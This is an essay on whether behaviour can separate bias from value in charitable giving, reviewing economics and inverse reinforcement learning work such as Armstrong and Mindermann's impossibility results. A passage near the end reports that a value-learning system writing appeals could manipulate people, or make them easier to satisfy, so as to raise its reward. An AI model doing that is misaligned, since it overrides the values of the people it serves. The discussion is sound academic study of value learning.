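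Kőszegi and Rabin give an example with a fair coin in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*. After three heads in a row, a woman turns down a bet that pays 120 dollars for heads and 90 for tails, and takes one that pays 85 for heads and 120 for tails. The bet she takes pays less on average, so she must think that tails is more likely. After three tails she bets on heads in the same way, and when she has seen no flips, she takes the better bet. The obvious explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a side of the coin is "due" if it hasn't come up for a while.

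Now she has to choose between two bets that pay in fruit, again after three heads. One pays four apples for heads and four oranges for tails. The other pays five oranges for heads and five apples for tails. She chooses the first. Since she thinks tails is more likely, she has accepted less fruit for a better chance of getting oranges, so she probably prefers oranges. A researcher who insisted she makes no mistakes would have to suppose that she likes betting on tails after heads, and could then infer nothing about which fruit she prefers.

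This method would work well for a donor with false beliefs about a charity. Nora, for example, could bet on how many children her 20 dollars will treat. But false beliefs explain little of the flat giving in the bird survey. If those respondents made a mistake, it was in how strongly they felt, and bets about the facts wouldn't reveal it.

Kőszegi and Rabin also propose having people bet on their own future choices. A donor might bet that she will give ten times as much when there are ten times as many patients, and then fail to do so. This would show that she was wrong about herself, but not whether the bet or the gift was closer to her values. Kőszegi and Rabin discuss a similar case, in which a pregnant woman expects to give birth without an anaesthetic and then asks for one during labour. If she had underestimated the pain, her later choice is the better guide to her welfare, but if she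 lacked the self-control to carry out her plan, her earlier choice is. They think economists can often settle such cases by finding other situations in which the two explanations predict different behaviour. For a photograph that doubles a gift, someone would have to find a situation in which a donor would behave differently depending on whether the photograph had exaggerated her concern or made it accurate.

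An alternative is to look for mistakes in contradictions between a person's choices. Seror (2024), in *Semi-Parametric Approach to Behavioral Biases*, starts from a family of possible distortions, such as perceiving quantities on a logarithmic scale. His method undoes the distortion at many strengths and keeps the strength at which the corrected choices contradict each other least. He applied it to an investment experiment and to supermarket purchase records. Two distortions of attention, salience and inattention, accounted for more than 99 percent of the contradictions for every decision-maker. Salience draws too much attention to whatever stands out, and inattention keeps people too close to a default.

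Seror's uncorrected estimates from the investment data overstated people's risk aversion. Once he removed the distortions, the association between risk aversion and being female or older also became much weaker. If giving has similar distortions, a learner that doesn't correct for them could infer the wrong values for whole groups of donors.

But the 99 percent figure is about attention, not logarithmic perception, and the method works only on choices that contradict each other. A donor whose felt value is always w × n^0.02 never contradicts herself. She prefers saving more birds to fewer, and her trade-offs between birds and money all fit a single utility function. Correcting her choices can't make them more consistent, so the search for consistency gives no reason to change γ.

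### Working backwards from a model of the mistake

Economists can also assume a model of the mistake and use it to infer what a person truly prefers. In *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, Rubinstein and Salant (2012) call this model a distortion function. It lists, for each true ranking a person might have, all the rankings she might express. A researcher then looks for true rankings that could each have produced every ranking she did express. If there are none, the model is wrong.

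They show how powerful this can be with an abstract example, here applied to charities. A donor ranks four charities twice, first as CBAD and then as DBAC, so she puts B above A both times. Suppose that whenever she reverses two charities in her true ranking, she also reverses the order of each of them relative to every charity in between. Then her true ranking can't be CBAD, because A lies between B and D in that ranking, and her second answer reverses B and D without reversing B and A. The same reasoning excludes every other ranking with B above A. The only two rankings that remain are CABD and DABC, which both put A above B.

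A foundation that trusted this model would fund A ahead of B, although the donor put B first every time it asked. This may be right if the model is right. But the donor's answers can only show that the model is possible, and they also fit the simpler explanation that she prefers B. When several models fit, Rubinstein and Salant keep every ranking that could be the donor's true one under at least one of them. For flat giving, they would keep both the ranking of a donor with a strong compression bias and the ranking of a donor with no bias who cares little about numbers.

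Evans and colleagues compare such explanations by their probability. Their program considers many simulated people who differ in what they value, what they believe, how noisy their choices are and how strong their bias is. It calculates how likely each of them would be to make the observed choices, multiplies this by how plausible that person was beforehand, and obtains a probability for every combination of values and bias:

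P(person | choices) ∝ P(choices | person) × P(person)

The bias in their program is hyperbolic discounting, in which an outcome d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. If k is 1, a person values 110 dollars tomorrow at 55 dollars, so she prefers 100 dollars today. But she prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, because at that distance the discounts are nearly equal. Once the 30 days have passed, she will prefer the 100 dollars, and only some people foresee that they will change their minds in this way.

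In one of their examples, a woman looking for lunch sets off on the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and goes in. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she could have gone to another branch closer to where she started. The program infers that either her choices are very noisy or she prefers the café and failed to foresee the temptation. In another example, someone eats at the doughnut shop on two days and at the café on one, taking a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnuts. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café, whereas a version that does not model the bias infers a preference for doughnuts.

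Evans and colleagues showed the same three days to 50 people, and 54 percent thought the person preferred the café. They regard this as agreement with the program, but their 95 percent interval of plus or minus 7 points includes an even split. A separate experiment with 120 people gives better support. Participants who knew that the walker was familiar with the restaurants and had chosen the café before gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved temptation. Others, who knew less about the walker, more often suggested that she had a false belief or simply liked one doughnut shop better, and the program also rated these explanations above temptation. Agreement between the program and human judges can't prove that either is right, and Evans and colleagues name better standards of comparison as a priority for later work.

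The same approach could work for giving, with γ and m in place of the discount rate. Under the Boltzmann rule, Nora's choices implied that she valued treating the photographed child one unit more than treating the other ten, so in the illustrative model w × m − w × 10^γ must equal 1. With w at 1, this is true if γ is 1 and m is 11, if γ is 0.3 and m is 3, or if γ is 0 and m is 2. Observing another hundred choices between the same two appeals wouldn't help the learner distinguish these possibilities, so its conclusion would depend on its prior assumptions. The walk to the café was informative because a taste for doughnuts and a failure to foresee temptation predicted different routes. Similarly, the learner needs to observe Nora's choices between appeals with different numbers of children, with and without photographs.

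Even with those appeals, the learner would find out only how Nora responds to numbers and photographs. Evans and colleagues decided in advance that the utility before discounting is what a person really wants. Someone who applies their method to gifts must likewise decide in advance that the value with γ and m set to 1 is what the donor really wants, and must also choose a reference point.

### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

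With all these methods, someone must name the bias first. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn from data how a person plans. They used a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and produces a plan. If the network learns to plan as a person does, biases included, a researcher can search for the rewards that would make it reproduce her behaviour.

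Almost any rewards fit some planner, so they needed assumptions. They first assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough, because a person who seeks the best outcome behaves exactly like one who has the opposite rewards and seeks the worst outcome. They therefore added one of two further assumptions. The first is that the researcher knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. The second is that the person is close to optimal, so the network first learns to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusts to the person's behaviour.

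They tested both versions on simulated agents that moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents were optimal, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and each kind came with and without random noise. To score a method, they let a perfect planner pursue the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward it obtained. On average, the planner obtained 90 percent when the network had learned from tasks with known rewards, 86 percent when the network had started close to optimal, 80 percent when they assumed a Boltzmann-rational agent, and 67 percent when they assumed an optimal one.

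Learning the bias helped, but it also introduced error because neural networks plan imprecisely. For an optimal agent, an exact planning algorithm recovered rewards worth 98 percent of the maximum, compared with 86 to 89 percent for the two learned versions. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss far exceeds the benefit of learning the bias, but their full results are more favourable to learning. When the agent's choices followed the Boltzmann rule, the exact algorithm recovered rewards worth only 9 percent of the maximum, and its average over all agents was 72 percent. Real donors are surely noisy, so the network's imprecision may be worth accepting.

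Another of their results suggests that a model of donors could predict gifts well without having learned what donors value. When the network didn't start close to optimal, the rewards it found were worth less than 3 percent of the maximum, so it had learned almost nothing about what the agent wanted. Yet for the optimal agent, this version predicted 72 percent of moves in new grids, compared with 64 percent for the version that did start close to optimal.

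For charitable giving, the assumption that people are close to optimal works against the second view, because a network that starts from it will tend to explain flat giving as a preference rather than a bias. The version with known rewards looks more promising. Researchers could pay participants a fixed sum for every patient they save in a game, so that every patient counts equally, and check whether the participants still respond too little to the number. But they would then have to assume that the same distortion affects real gifts. Shah and colleagues call their assumption of constant planning strong, because people may have different biases in different tasks. A donor looking at a photograph of a sick child probably won't multiply by the number of patients the way a participant paid for each one probably would.

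### Models that keep the shortcuts

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) use similar models for almost the opposite purpose. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, they want to reproduce the shortcuts people use in moral choices, partly because people may not trust a system that reasons differently from them. They asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney. A group of 15 saw each patient's number of dependents, expected gain in years of life, alcohol consumption and criminal record, and a group of 40 saw a slightly different list.

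In their model, a person first edits each fact about a patient. She may ignore it, consider only whether it passes a threshold, or put it on a logarithmic scale. She then adds up the edited values for each patient, and the difference between the totals determines how likely she is to choose one over the other. They fit a separate curve for every fact and every participant. The curve for the number of dependents corresponds to n^γ, but can take any monotonic shape.

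The best version predicted 90 percent of choices in both groups, while an ordinary logistic regression, which gives each fact a fixed weight per unit, predicted 90 and 89 percent. The improvement is tiny, so the model's main advantage is that people can read it. For one participant, the difference between no dependents and one mattered far more than that between one and two, and extra years of life mattered only when the patient had no dependents.

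A threshold like this is harder to correct than a smooth curve. If γ is 0.5, the person's choices still contain information about how much she responds to each additional dependent, so a learner with a reference point can undo the compression. If she treats every number above zero as the same, her choices contain no such information, and the learner can only replace her rule with another one.

It is also unclear whether anyone should straighten the curve. Cousins and colleagues describe the logarithm as a way to express diminishing returns, which would make the curve part of what the person values. Someone who holds the second view would instead treat it as a bias, compression, and straighten it. The fitted model can't show which interpretation is right, but a participant who sees her own curve could at least say whether she meant the second dependent to count for so little.

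## Third view: trust only choices that survive a change of presentation

Economists who hold the third view, the most cautious of the three, infer that a donor wants to support a clinic only if she would give no matter how the clinic presented its appeal. If she gives when the letter includes a photograph but refuses when it doesn't, they draw no conclusion about whether she wants to support it.

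### Keeping the choices that don't conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, give the strictest version of this view. They divide every decision into the person's options and the conditions under which she chooses, such as the time of day, the default option, or a number she has just seen. Other economists call these conditions frames, meaning features of the presentation that supposedly don't affect which option she prefers. Bernheim and Rangel count option x as better for her than option y only if she never chooses y when x is available, in any frame. If she sometimes chooses each, they rank neither above the other.

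They prove that this ranking never contains a cycle, however erratic the person's choices are, so any finite list of options has at least one that no other option beats. They also prove that no other criterion can rank more pairs of options without sometimes overruling a choice she made.

Because it is so cautious, the criterion often gives no answer. Suppose the two charities that write to Nora swap styles, so that the photograph now accompanies the appeal for ten children, and she starts choosing the ten. Her choices now conflict, and a system acting for her can't use the criterion to decide where to send her 20 dollars. Even without the swap, she chose the ten 27 times in a hundred, and if the criterion is read literally, one such choice is enough to leave the two appeals unranked. Anyone who applies it to noisy data has to decide how many stray choices to ignore.

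Sometimes the result is a range of weights. Bernheim and Rangel describe a consumer who maximises

U = u(y) + d × v(z)

where y and z are amounts of two goods, and an arbitrary number that she saw beforehand changes d. For a donor, y could be the money she keeps, z the number of treatments she pays for, and d her weight on treatments. One option is better for her only if it is better at both the lowest and the highest value of d. Suppose a photograph raises d from 1 to 2, and v is 1 for a single treatment. If paying for the treatment costs her 0.5 units of u, she pays with or without the photograph, so paying is better. If it costs 1.5 units, she pays only with the photograph, and the criterion is silent. The second view had to decide which of the two weights was the accurate one. Bernheim and Rangel keep both, and show that as the gap between them closes, their criterion approaches ordinary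 revealed preference.

Bernheim and Rangel would also discard choices that people make while misunderstanding their options. They call such a choice a mistake if the person's better-informed choices contradict it. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look left, see no traffic and step in front of a car coming from the right. Stepping out is poor evidence of what they want, because they think the road is clear. The rule would exclude a donation from someone who misread a thousand children as a hundred, but not one from someone who read the number correctly and felt nothing about it, so it leaves most flat giving in place.

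Asking the donor which of her conflicting choices should count doesn't settle the matter either, because her answer is another choice made in a particular frame.

### Why a photograph is a frame and a number isn't

This view depends on how we distinguish a frame from an option. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if someone else made the decision. A car stays red no matter who picks it, so its colour is part of the option. The time at which a person chooses changes when someone else decides for her, so it is part of the frame.

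By this test, the photograph in a letter is a frame, because Nora would not be looking at it if a system gave on her behalf. The number of children treated is part of the outcome, since the same gift treats ten children whether Nora or the system makes it. The method can therefore handle patterns like the identifiable victim effect, but apparently not scope neglect.

The test assumes that what someone picks for herself is a guide to what others should pick for her. That isn't always true. Norma, for example, splits her money out of guilt but would love someone else to give her all of it.

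A photograph can also change the outcome a donor is choosing. If the gift pays for the treatment of the girl in the picture, and would otherwise pay for a different child's, then her identity is part of the outcome, and a donor may want to help that girl in particular. To treat identification as a frame, an experimenter has to make both appeals fund the same thing. Even then, the experimenter is still assuming that the name and the face don't change what donors prefer.

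### Four assumptions about one letter

Bernheim and Rangel's criterion requires knowing what the same person would do in several frames, but most donors receive only one version of a letter. Goldin and Reck's *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2018) shows what can still be learned from two groups that each see one frame.

Suppose a clinic asks for 20 dollars, the cost of treating one child. Half of its letters describe a named child it treated last year, and the other half give statistics about its patients. In both cases the money treats the next child in the queue. Of the people who read about the named child, 65 percent give, compared with 40 percent of those who read the statistics. These donors are invented. Goldin and Reck use the same percentages for internet customers, 65 percent of whom let a company use their data when consent is the default and 40 percent when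 it isn't.

They need four assumptions. One is *frame separability*, which means that whether a person would rather keep her 20 dollars or have the clinic use them doesn't depend on which letter she opened. This fails if she takes the child's story as evidence that the clinic is genuine, because the letter then changes what she expects her money to do. The clinic could test for this by adding the same independent audit to both letters. If the story works as evidence, the audit should narrow the gap between 65 and 40.

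*Frame exogeneity* means that the people who receive one version of a letter would respond to each version in the same way as those who receive the other. Random assignment ensures this. If a charity instead sends stories to loyal donors and statistics to strangers, the assumption fails, and the charity's records would make the story look more effective than it is.

The *consistency principle* is the assumption that consistent choosers, the people who would do the same thing after either letter, prefer what they choose. Goldin and Reck apply this assumption only to consistent choosers, whereas in ordinary revealed preference analysis it applies to everyone.

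Finally, *frame monotonicity* means that describing a named child instead of presenting statistics can lead people to give but never leads someone who would have given to refuse. The assumption fails for someone who would have given after reading the statistics but throws the letter away because they find stories about sick children manipulative.

### What 65 and 40 percent reveal

With these assumptions, the arithmetic is short. Anyone who gives after the statistics would also have given after the story, so 40 percent of people give either way. Anyone who refuses after the story would also have refused after the statistics, so 35 percent refuse either way. Together they make up the 75 percent who are consistent choosers. Writing n for the share who give after the named child and s for the share who give after the statistics, the share of consistent choosers who prefer to give is

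s / (s + 1 − n) = 0.40 / 0.75 ≈ 0.53

The clinic learns this without seeing anyone respond to both letters, though it can't tell whether a particular person who gave after reading the story is consistent.

The other 25 percent give only after the story. If a share q of them really prefer to give, the share of the whole population that prefers to give is 0.40 + 0.25q. The data don't restrict q, so the answer could be anywhere between 40 and 65 percent, the two response rates the clinic started with. This range excludes the possibility that, under both letters, most people give when they would prefer not to or refuse when they would prefer to give, though it may still seem wide given that it took four assumptions to reach.

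The estimates depend largely on monotonicity. Without it, up to 35 percent of people could be contrarians who give only after the statistics, and the share who prefer to give could be anything from 5 to 100 percent. Even then, at least 53 percent of consistent choosers would prefer to give. Researchers can't test monotonicity directly when each person sees only one letter, but they can refute it by finding a group, such as older donors, in which fewer people give after the story than after the statistics.

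The swayed quarter may also have no hidden preference at all. According to Thoma (2020), the economist Robert Sugden has made a powerful case against crediting people with "latent" coherent preferences when their choices conflict. Goldin and Reck accept that someone who takes this position should stop at the 53 percent and ignore q. A system that spends money for all the donors can't stop there, because it also has to decide what to do with the swayed quarter's money.

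### Narrowing the range

The answer is 53 percent for the whole population if swayed people want the same things as everyone else. That is the easiest assumption, but Goldin and Reck's own data show why it is risky. They studied a large American company where new employees had to sign up to join the pension plan until April 1998, and after that were enrolled unless they opted out. Participation rose from 49 to 86 percent. By the same arithmetic, 63 percent of employees were consistent choosers, and 78 percent of those preferred to be in the plan.

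But the highest-paid employees were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than the lowest-paid, and the consistent choosers among them were much more likely to want the pension. Goldin and Reck matched swayed employees to consistent ones of the same pay, age, sex and race, and estimated that 71 percent of the swayed employees wanted the pension. The estimate fell to 56 percent when they instead assumed that people follow the default because little is at stake for them. For the whole workforce, the two methods gave estimates of 75 and 69 percent.

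The second explanation seems to fit donors better. A story easily sways someone who barely minds whether she keeps her 20 dollars, while someone who cares a great deal about the clinic gives with or without it. If so, the quarter who were swayed differ from consistent choosers in how much they care, and matching on age and income won't remove that difference.

Better evidence comes from something that changes how easily people are swayed without changing what they want. Goldin and Reck call this a *decision-quality instrument* and give time pressure as one example. Suppose the clinic's 65 and 40 percent came from people who had to answer within seconds, and another randomly chosen group had as long as they liked. The percentages below follow Goldin and Reck's hypothetical figures for the internet customers.

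| | In a hurry | With time to think |
|---|---|---|
| Give after the named child | 65% | 50% |
| Give after the statistics | 40% | 45% |
| Consistent choosers | 75% | 95% |
| Consistent choosers who prefer to give | 53% | 47% |
| Everyone who prefers to give | 40–65% | 45–50% |

Time to think makes another 20 percent of people consistent. The share who give after either letter rises by only 5 points, from 40 to 45, so a quarter of these newly consistent people prefer to give. Assuming that swayed people resemble the rest would have been badly wrong. Only 5 percent of people are still swayed. The share of consistent choosers who prefer to give fell as more people became consistent, and if we extend that trend in a straight line to the point where everyone is consistent, we estimate that about 46 percent of the population prefers to give.

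This also assumes that extra time makes nobody less consistent and doesn't change what anyone prefers. Goldin and Reck suggest testing the second assumption by checking whether time affects choices that no frame affects. That assumption may not hold for charitable giving. If feelings for a named child are the accurate response and statistics numb people, a donor who thinks for ten minutes may talk herself out of what she values. Her answers would then be more consistent but further from her values.

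### From a yes or no to a weight

So far the method shows how many people prefer to give 20 dollars. To measure how much weight they place on a child, Goldin and Reck need the price to vary. The clinic could ask different groups for different amounts to treat one child, and apply the four assumptions separately at each price. The response rates here are again invented.

| Price of treating one child | Give after the named child | Give after the statistics |
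|---|---|---|
| $10 | 75% | 60% |
| $20 | 65% | 40% |
| $40 | 45% | 25% |

At 10 dollars, at least 60 percent prefer to give, and at 40 dollars, at most 45 percent do. The median person's weight on treating one child is therefore between 10 and 40 dollars of her own money. At 20 dollars, the majority prefers to give under one letter but not the other, so the data can't narrow the range further. The range also shares a problem with the first view, since a dollar is worth more to some donors than to others and a warm glow may account for part of the payment.

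Donors usually choose how much to give instead of accepting or refusing a fixed amount. Goldin and Reck, in their *Online Appendix* (2018), extend the method to ordered options, which could be gifts of 0, 10, 20 or 50 dollars. Under their assumptions, a person's preferred gift lies between the gifts she would make in the two frames. If she would give 6 dollars after the statistics and 12 after the story, her preferred gift is somewhere from 6 to 12 dollars. They also allow for frames of different strength, such as a small and a large photograph. They then compare the two most extreme versions, and count someone as consistent only if she would make the same choice in every version.

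### Finding a frame for numbers

Now suppose the clinic finds a cheaper drug, so that each payment in the table treats ten children instead of one, and the response rates stay the same. The method again puts the median weight between 10 and 40 dollars, but for ten children, which is 1 to 4 dollars per child. Both ranges allow for the effect of the story, yet they don't overlap, so they can't both be right if the weight per child is fixed. There is still no visible failure in the method's assumptions, because a person who would pay 20 dollars after either letter, whether for one child or ten, is a consistent chooser in both experiments.

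Goldin and Reck describe the same weakness in the pension example. An employee who saves too little because she cares too much about today may refuse the pension under either default, and their method then counts her as preferring not to have it. The method can remove only mistakes caused by a frame that the researcher varies. If a bias is the same in every presentation, the method takes choices at face value, as ordinary revealed preference does. On scope neglect, the third view therefore leads to the same conclusion as the first, although nobody who holds the third view has argued that flat giving expresses what donors value.

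Calling the number of children a frame would not help, because we would then be assuming that donors don't care how many children their money treats, which is the question at issue.

The method requires a change of presentation that makes the number easier or harder to judge without changing it. Showing a program alone or next to another might do this. Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) gives a standard example with two dictionaries, one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover, the other with 10,000 entries and like new. People tend to value the intact dictionary more when they see each one separately, and the longer one more when they see both. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) explains that the comparison makes it obvious that one dictionary has twice as many entries. The same reversal occurs with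 two candidates for Congress, one who would create 5,000 jobs but has a misdemeanour conviction, and one who would create 1,000 jobs and has a clean record.

Offering donors two programs at once changes their options as well as the presentation, so an experimenter applying this approach could instead ask about one program and mention the other as background. Suppose a donor would offer 50 dollars to treat ten children and 50 to treat a thousand when she reads about each program alone. When the other program is mentioned, she would offer 20 dollars for the ten and 200 for the thousand. If her preferred gifts lie between her offers in the two frames, she would want to give 20 to 50 dollars for the ten and 50 to 200 for the thousand. The larger program is then worth between one and ten times as much to her as the smaller, which puts the exponent γ between 0 and 0.5 in the illustrative model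 of the second view. Her preferred gifts may therefore be the same for both programs, but they may also rise substantially with the number of children treated, which her separate offers did not show.

The range excludes a γ of 1, at which every child would count equally. The method could include that value only if some presentation led the donor to offer a hundred times as much for a hundred times as many children, which few donors could afford.

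Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, concludes that neither separate nor side-by-side presentation is reliable. Seeing the options side by side gives the donor more information, but it can also lead her to give too much weight to whatever differs between them, even when that difference hardly matters to people's experience. The number of entries in a dictionary matters to anyone who uses it, but a donor never experiences the difference between ten treated children and a thousand. Whether that difference should still guide her depends on whether she is giving for the children's sake or for her own.

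## Whether behaviour alone can separate bias from value

All three views rely on something that isn't in the gifts. To take gifts at face value, a learner must assume that donors act on their values apart from random error. To correct a bias it needs a reference point, and to compare frames it must assume that a photograph doesn't change what a donor prefers. More data might seem to be the remedy. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it isn't, and they make the learner's task as easy as they can. They suppose that it already knows a person's policy, meaning what she would do in every situation she could face, so it has nothing left to observe. It then has to find a planner p and a reward function R that together produce the policy π:

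p(R) = π

### Four accounts of two gifts

Suppose a donor named Ruth gives 10 dollars when an appeal describes one named child and 5 dollars when it describes 1,000 unnamed children with the same illness. These two gifts are her whole policy. At least four decompositions of that policy into values and bias reproduce both gifts.

| Decomposition | What Ruth values | How she turns values into gifts | Her gifts | What a system acting for her should fund |
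|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-value | Helping the named child is worth $10 to her, and helping the thousand is worth $5 | She gives what the help is worth to her | $10 and $5 | The named child |
| Indifferent | Nothing | She gives $10 for a named child and $5 for a crowd, whatever she values | $10 and $5 | Either |
| Negated | Helping the named child is as bad as losing $10, and helping the thousand is as bad as losing $5 | She gives more the worse the result is by her own standards | $10 and $5 | Neither, or the thousand if it must choose |
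| Bias-aware | Helping any child is worth $5, so helping the thousand is worth $5,000 | She ignores the number of children and doubles her gift for a name | $10 and $5 | The thousand |

The face-value account gives an unnamed child a weight of half a cent, one two-thousandth of the named child's weight. The bias-aware account uses the second view's illustrative model with γ = 0 and m = 2, so the gifts are 5 × 2 and 5 × 1.

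Another gift wouldn't rule out any of these accounts. If Ruth gave 6 dollars for 10,000 children, she would value helping them at 6 dollars on the face-value account and at minus 6 on the negated account. The indifferent account would gain one more rule. The bias-aware account would need a γ of about 0.08 instead of 0, with w and m adjusted to match. Asking her what she wants wouldn't exclude the strange accounts either, because her answers are behaviour too, and if she acts against her values, she may also misreport them.

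Ruth's two gifts are perfectly consistent with her wanting the children to stay ill. Nobody would believe that explanation, but the reason for rejecting it must come from something other than the gifts.

### Every reward function fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy, as the indifferent Ruth does. Her gifts are therefore compatible with any values.

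Probability doesn't get around this. To work out how likely a policy is for someone with reward function R, a learner has to average over the planners she might have:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The sum runs over all planners, so the left side is undefined without P(p), a judgement about which planners are plausible. The program Evans and colleagues used to infer a taste for vegetarian food could assign probabilities because they had given it a short list of possible planners. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the difficulty to David Hume's argument that no set of facts implies what ought to be.

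They also consider how badly a system could do if it acted on the wrong values. A policy's regret is the gap between the value it achieves and the most that any policy could achieve. Whatever the system does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible in that environment. Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved this for systems that observe a corrupted version of their reward, and it applies here because a biased policy is also a corrupted signal of what someone values.

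The half arises because a policy that does well by one set of values does badly by their exact opposite. If a policy has the largest possible regret, D, under some values, then any other policy's regrets under those values and under their opposite add up to at least D, so one of the two must be at least D/2.

For example, suppose a system has 100 dollars to divide between two clinics. By Ruth's values, each dollar does one unit of good at one clinic and one unit of harm at the other, but the system has no information about which is which. If it sends everything to the wrong clinic, it achieves −100 instead of 100, a regret of 200. If it splits the money equally, it achieves 0, a regret of 100, and no other division guarantees a smaller regret.

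This bound describes the worst case over all reward functions, including those in which Ruth wants children to be ill. The bound no longer applies if those functions are excluded, but excluding them requires an assumption about her values that her gifts can't confirm.

The ambiguity is more dangerous when a system writes the appeals as well as learning from the gifts. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of software that shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers that they really like the products. If a new photograph triples Ruth's gifts, it may have helped her act on her values or overridden them, and both accounts fit everything she does before and after. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system maximising expected reward may even gain by making people easier to satisfy, as long as it gives some small probability to their new values being the right ones.

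### Why simplicity doesn't help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a preference known as Occam's razor. This preference may not rule out the Ruth who hates children, because absurd decompositions can also be simple. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three that are very simple as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something.

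One construction combines a reward function that is zero everywhere with a planner that produces the policy regardless of reward, as with the indifferent Ruth. Another combines a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives one point for whatever the person actually does and none for anything else. Ruth would get her point for giving exactly 10 dollars to the named child and would value nothing else. The last construction reverses both parts, so Ruth loses a point for whatever she does and always picks the action with the lowest reward.

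Every decomposition contains the policy, because applying the planner to the reward function shows what the person does. No decomposition can therefore be much shorter than the policy itself. The three absurd ones are close to this minimum because they add only a few lines of code to the policy. The bias-aware account of a real person would also need to record how each of her choices divides into value and error.

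The negated account survives for a different reason. If −p is the planner that does with R what p does with −R, then

−p(−R) = p(R)

so two minus signs turn any decomposition into one with the opposite values and the same behaviour. This works on the most sensible account of Ruth just as well as on the face-value one.

Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. Measuring running time would count against the greedy decomposition, because the program must check the policy once for every available action, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a shortcut that removes most of the delay. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, fails because each absurd decomposition has one trivial half. Requiring both halves to be equally complex would exclude these three decompositions, but it would still allow one that divides all situations into two groups and uses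 a different absurd decomposition in each.

### How much of this is proof

The results about program length depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the correct account of Ruth and every rival account takes a million characters. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which steps such as applying a planner to a reward function or reversing a sign add at most c to the length of a program. They leave the required size of c to intuition, and there is no accepted definition of a reasonable language. The assumption looks safe for ordinary programming languages, since each of these steps takes a line or two. Designing a language like the one in the example would require already knowing what Ruth values.

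Given such a language, they prove that the three absurd decompositions are within c of the shortest possible, and that every decomposition is within c of its negation. A small difference in length can still matter. A common way to turn simplicity into probability is to halve a theory's probability for each extra bit, so a difference of 20 bits would make the shorter account about a million times as likely as the longer one. But there is no reason for the correct account to be the shorter one, because an instruction to maximise is about as long as an instruction to minimise.

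They conjecture, but don't prove, that the account most people would find reasonable is much longer than the minimum. Their arguments are mostly qualitative, since a formal definition of "reasonable" would probably solve the whole problem. One argument is that a reasonable account must contain many numbers. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of those people has to include how much the digits swayed each person on each product.

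They also argue that judgements of rationality vary too much to be deduced from the policy alone. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle in decision theory, was rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of survey questions can also change how people assess their own values. A division of Ruth's behaviour into bias and values would therefore partly reflect the judgement of whoever made it.

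An obvious objection is that Ruth's policy includes what she would say about her own biases, so a short program could extract her answer and use that. But her answer depends on when and how someone asks, so the program has to specify which occasion counts. Specifying it may take very few characters, but nothing in her behaviour determines which occasion to choose.

The main conclusion doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the reasonable account turned out to be very short, it would only match the absurd ones in length, and its negation would still be a candidate. The conjecture matters for the stronger claim that a learner guided by simplicity would prefer an absurd account to a reasonable one.

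### Ambiguity that more observation can reduce

Computer scientists had long known that different values can produce the same behaviour, but much of the ambiguity they studied is milder and often arises because a person never faced the choice that would reveal her values. Suppose Ruth gives to a clinic that treats children and employs local nurses. A learning algorithm that assumes she chooses well can't infer from this gift whether she cares about the patients or the jobs. It can infer this from a later choice between a clinic with more patients and one with more nurses.

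Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much ambiguity remains under the standard models of behaviour, including optimal and Boltzmann-rational choice. They credit a 2021 paper by Cao and colleagues with showing that a learner can reduce it by combining observations from several environments. For a Boltzmann-rational person with ordinary exponential discounting, in which each further day of delay shrinks value by the same factor, what remains is called potential shaping. Two reward functions fit the same behaviour exactly when

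Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Q(s, a) is the total value of taking action a in situation s and choosing as well as possible afterwards, and Φ can be any function of the situation. So the person's choices reveal how much better one action is than another in the same situation. This is enough to find the best action, which makes the remaining ambiguity harmless for a system that acts in the same environment.

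It isn't harmless if the person discounts the future differently from how the system should. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied people who discount hyperbolically, both those who foresee changing their minds and those who don't. An invented example shows the problem. A charity's letter arrives, and a donor can bin it, which is worth 0, or open it and decide the next day whether to give. Anything a day away counts for half its value.

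| | Opening the letter | Giving | Refusing | Value of opening when tomorrow counts half | Value of opening without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | −2 | 3 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Edith | 0 | −1 | −4 | −0.5 | −1 |

Vera finds letters tedious but likes to give. Edith doesn't mind opening them, but once she has read one she feels bad if she gives and worse if she refuses. Both consider opening the letter half a point worse than binning it, and both prefer giving to refusing by 3 points, so they behave identically. Without impatience, however, Vera would open the letter and Edith would still bin it. A system meant to correct for impatience should therefore show Vera appeals and keep them away from Edith, but it couldn't tell from their behaviour which woman was which.

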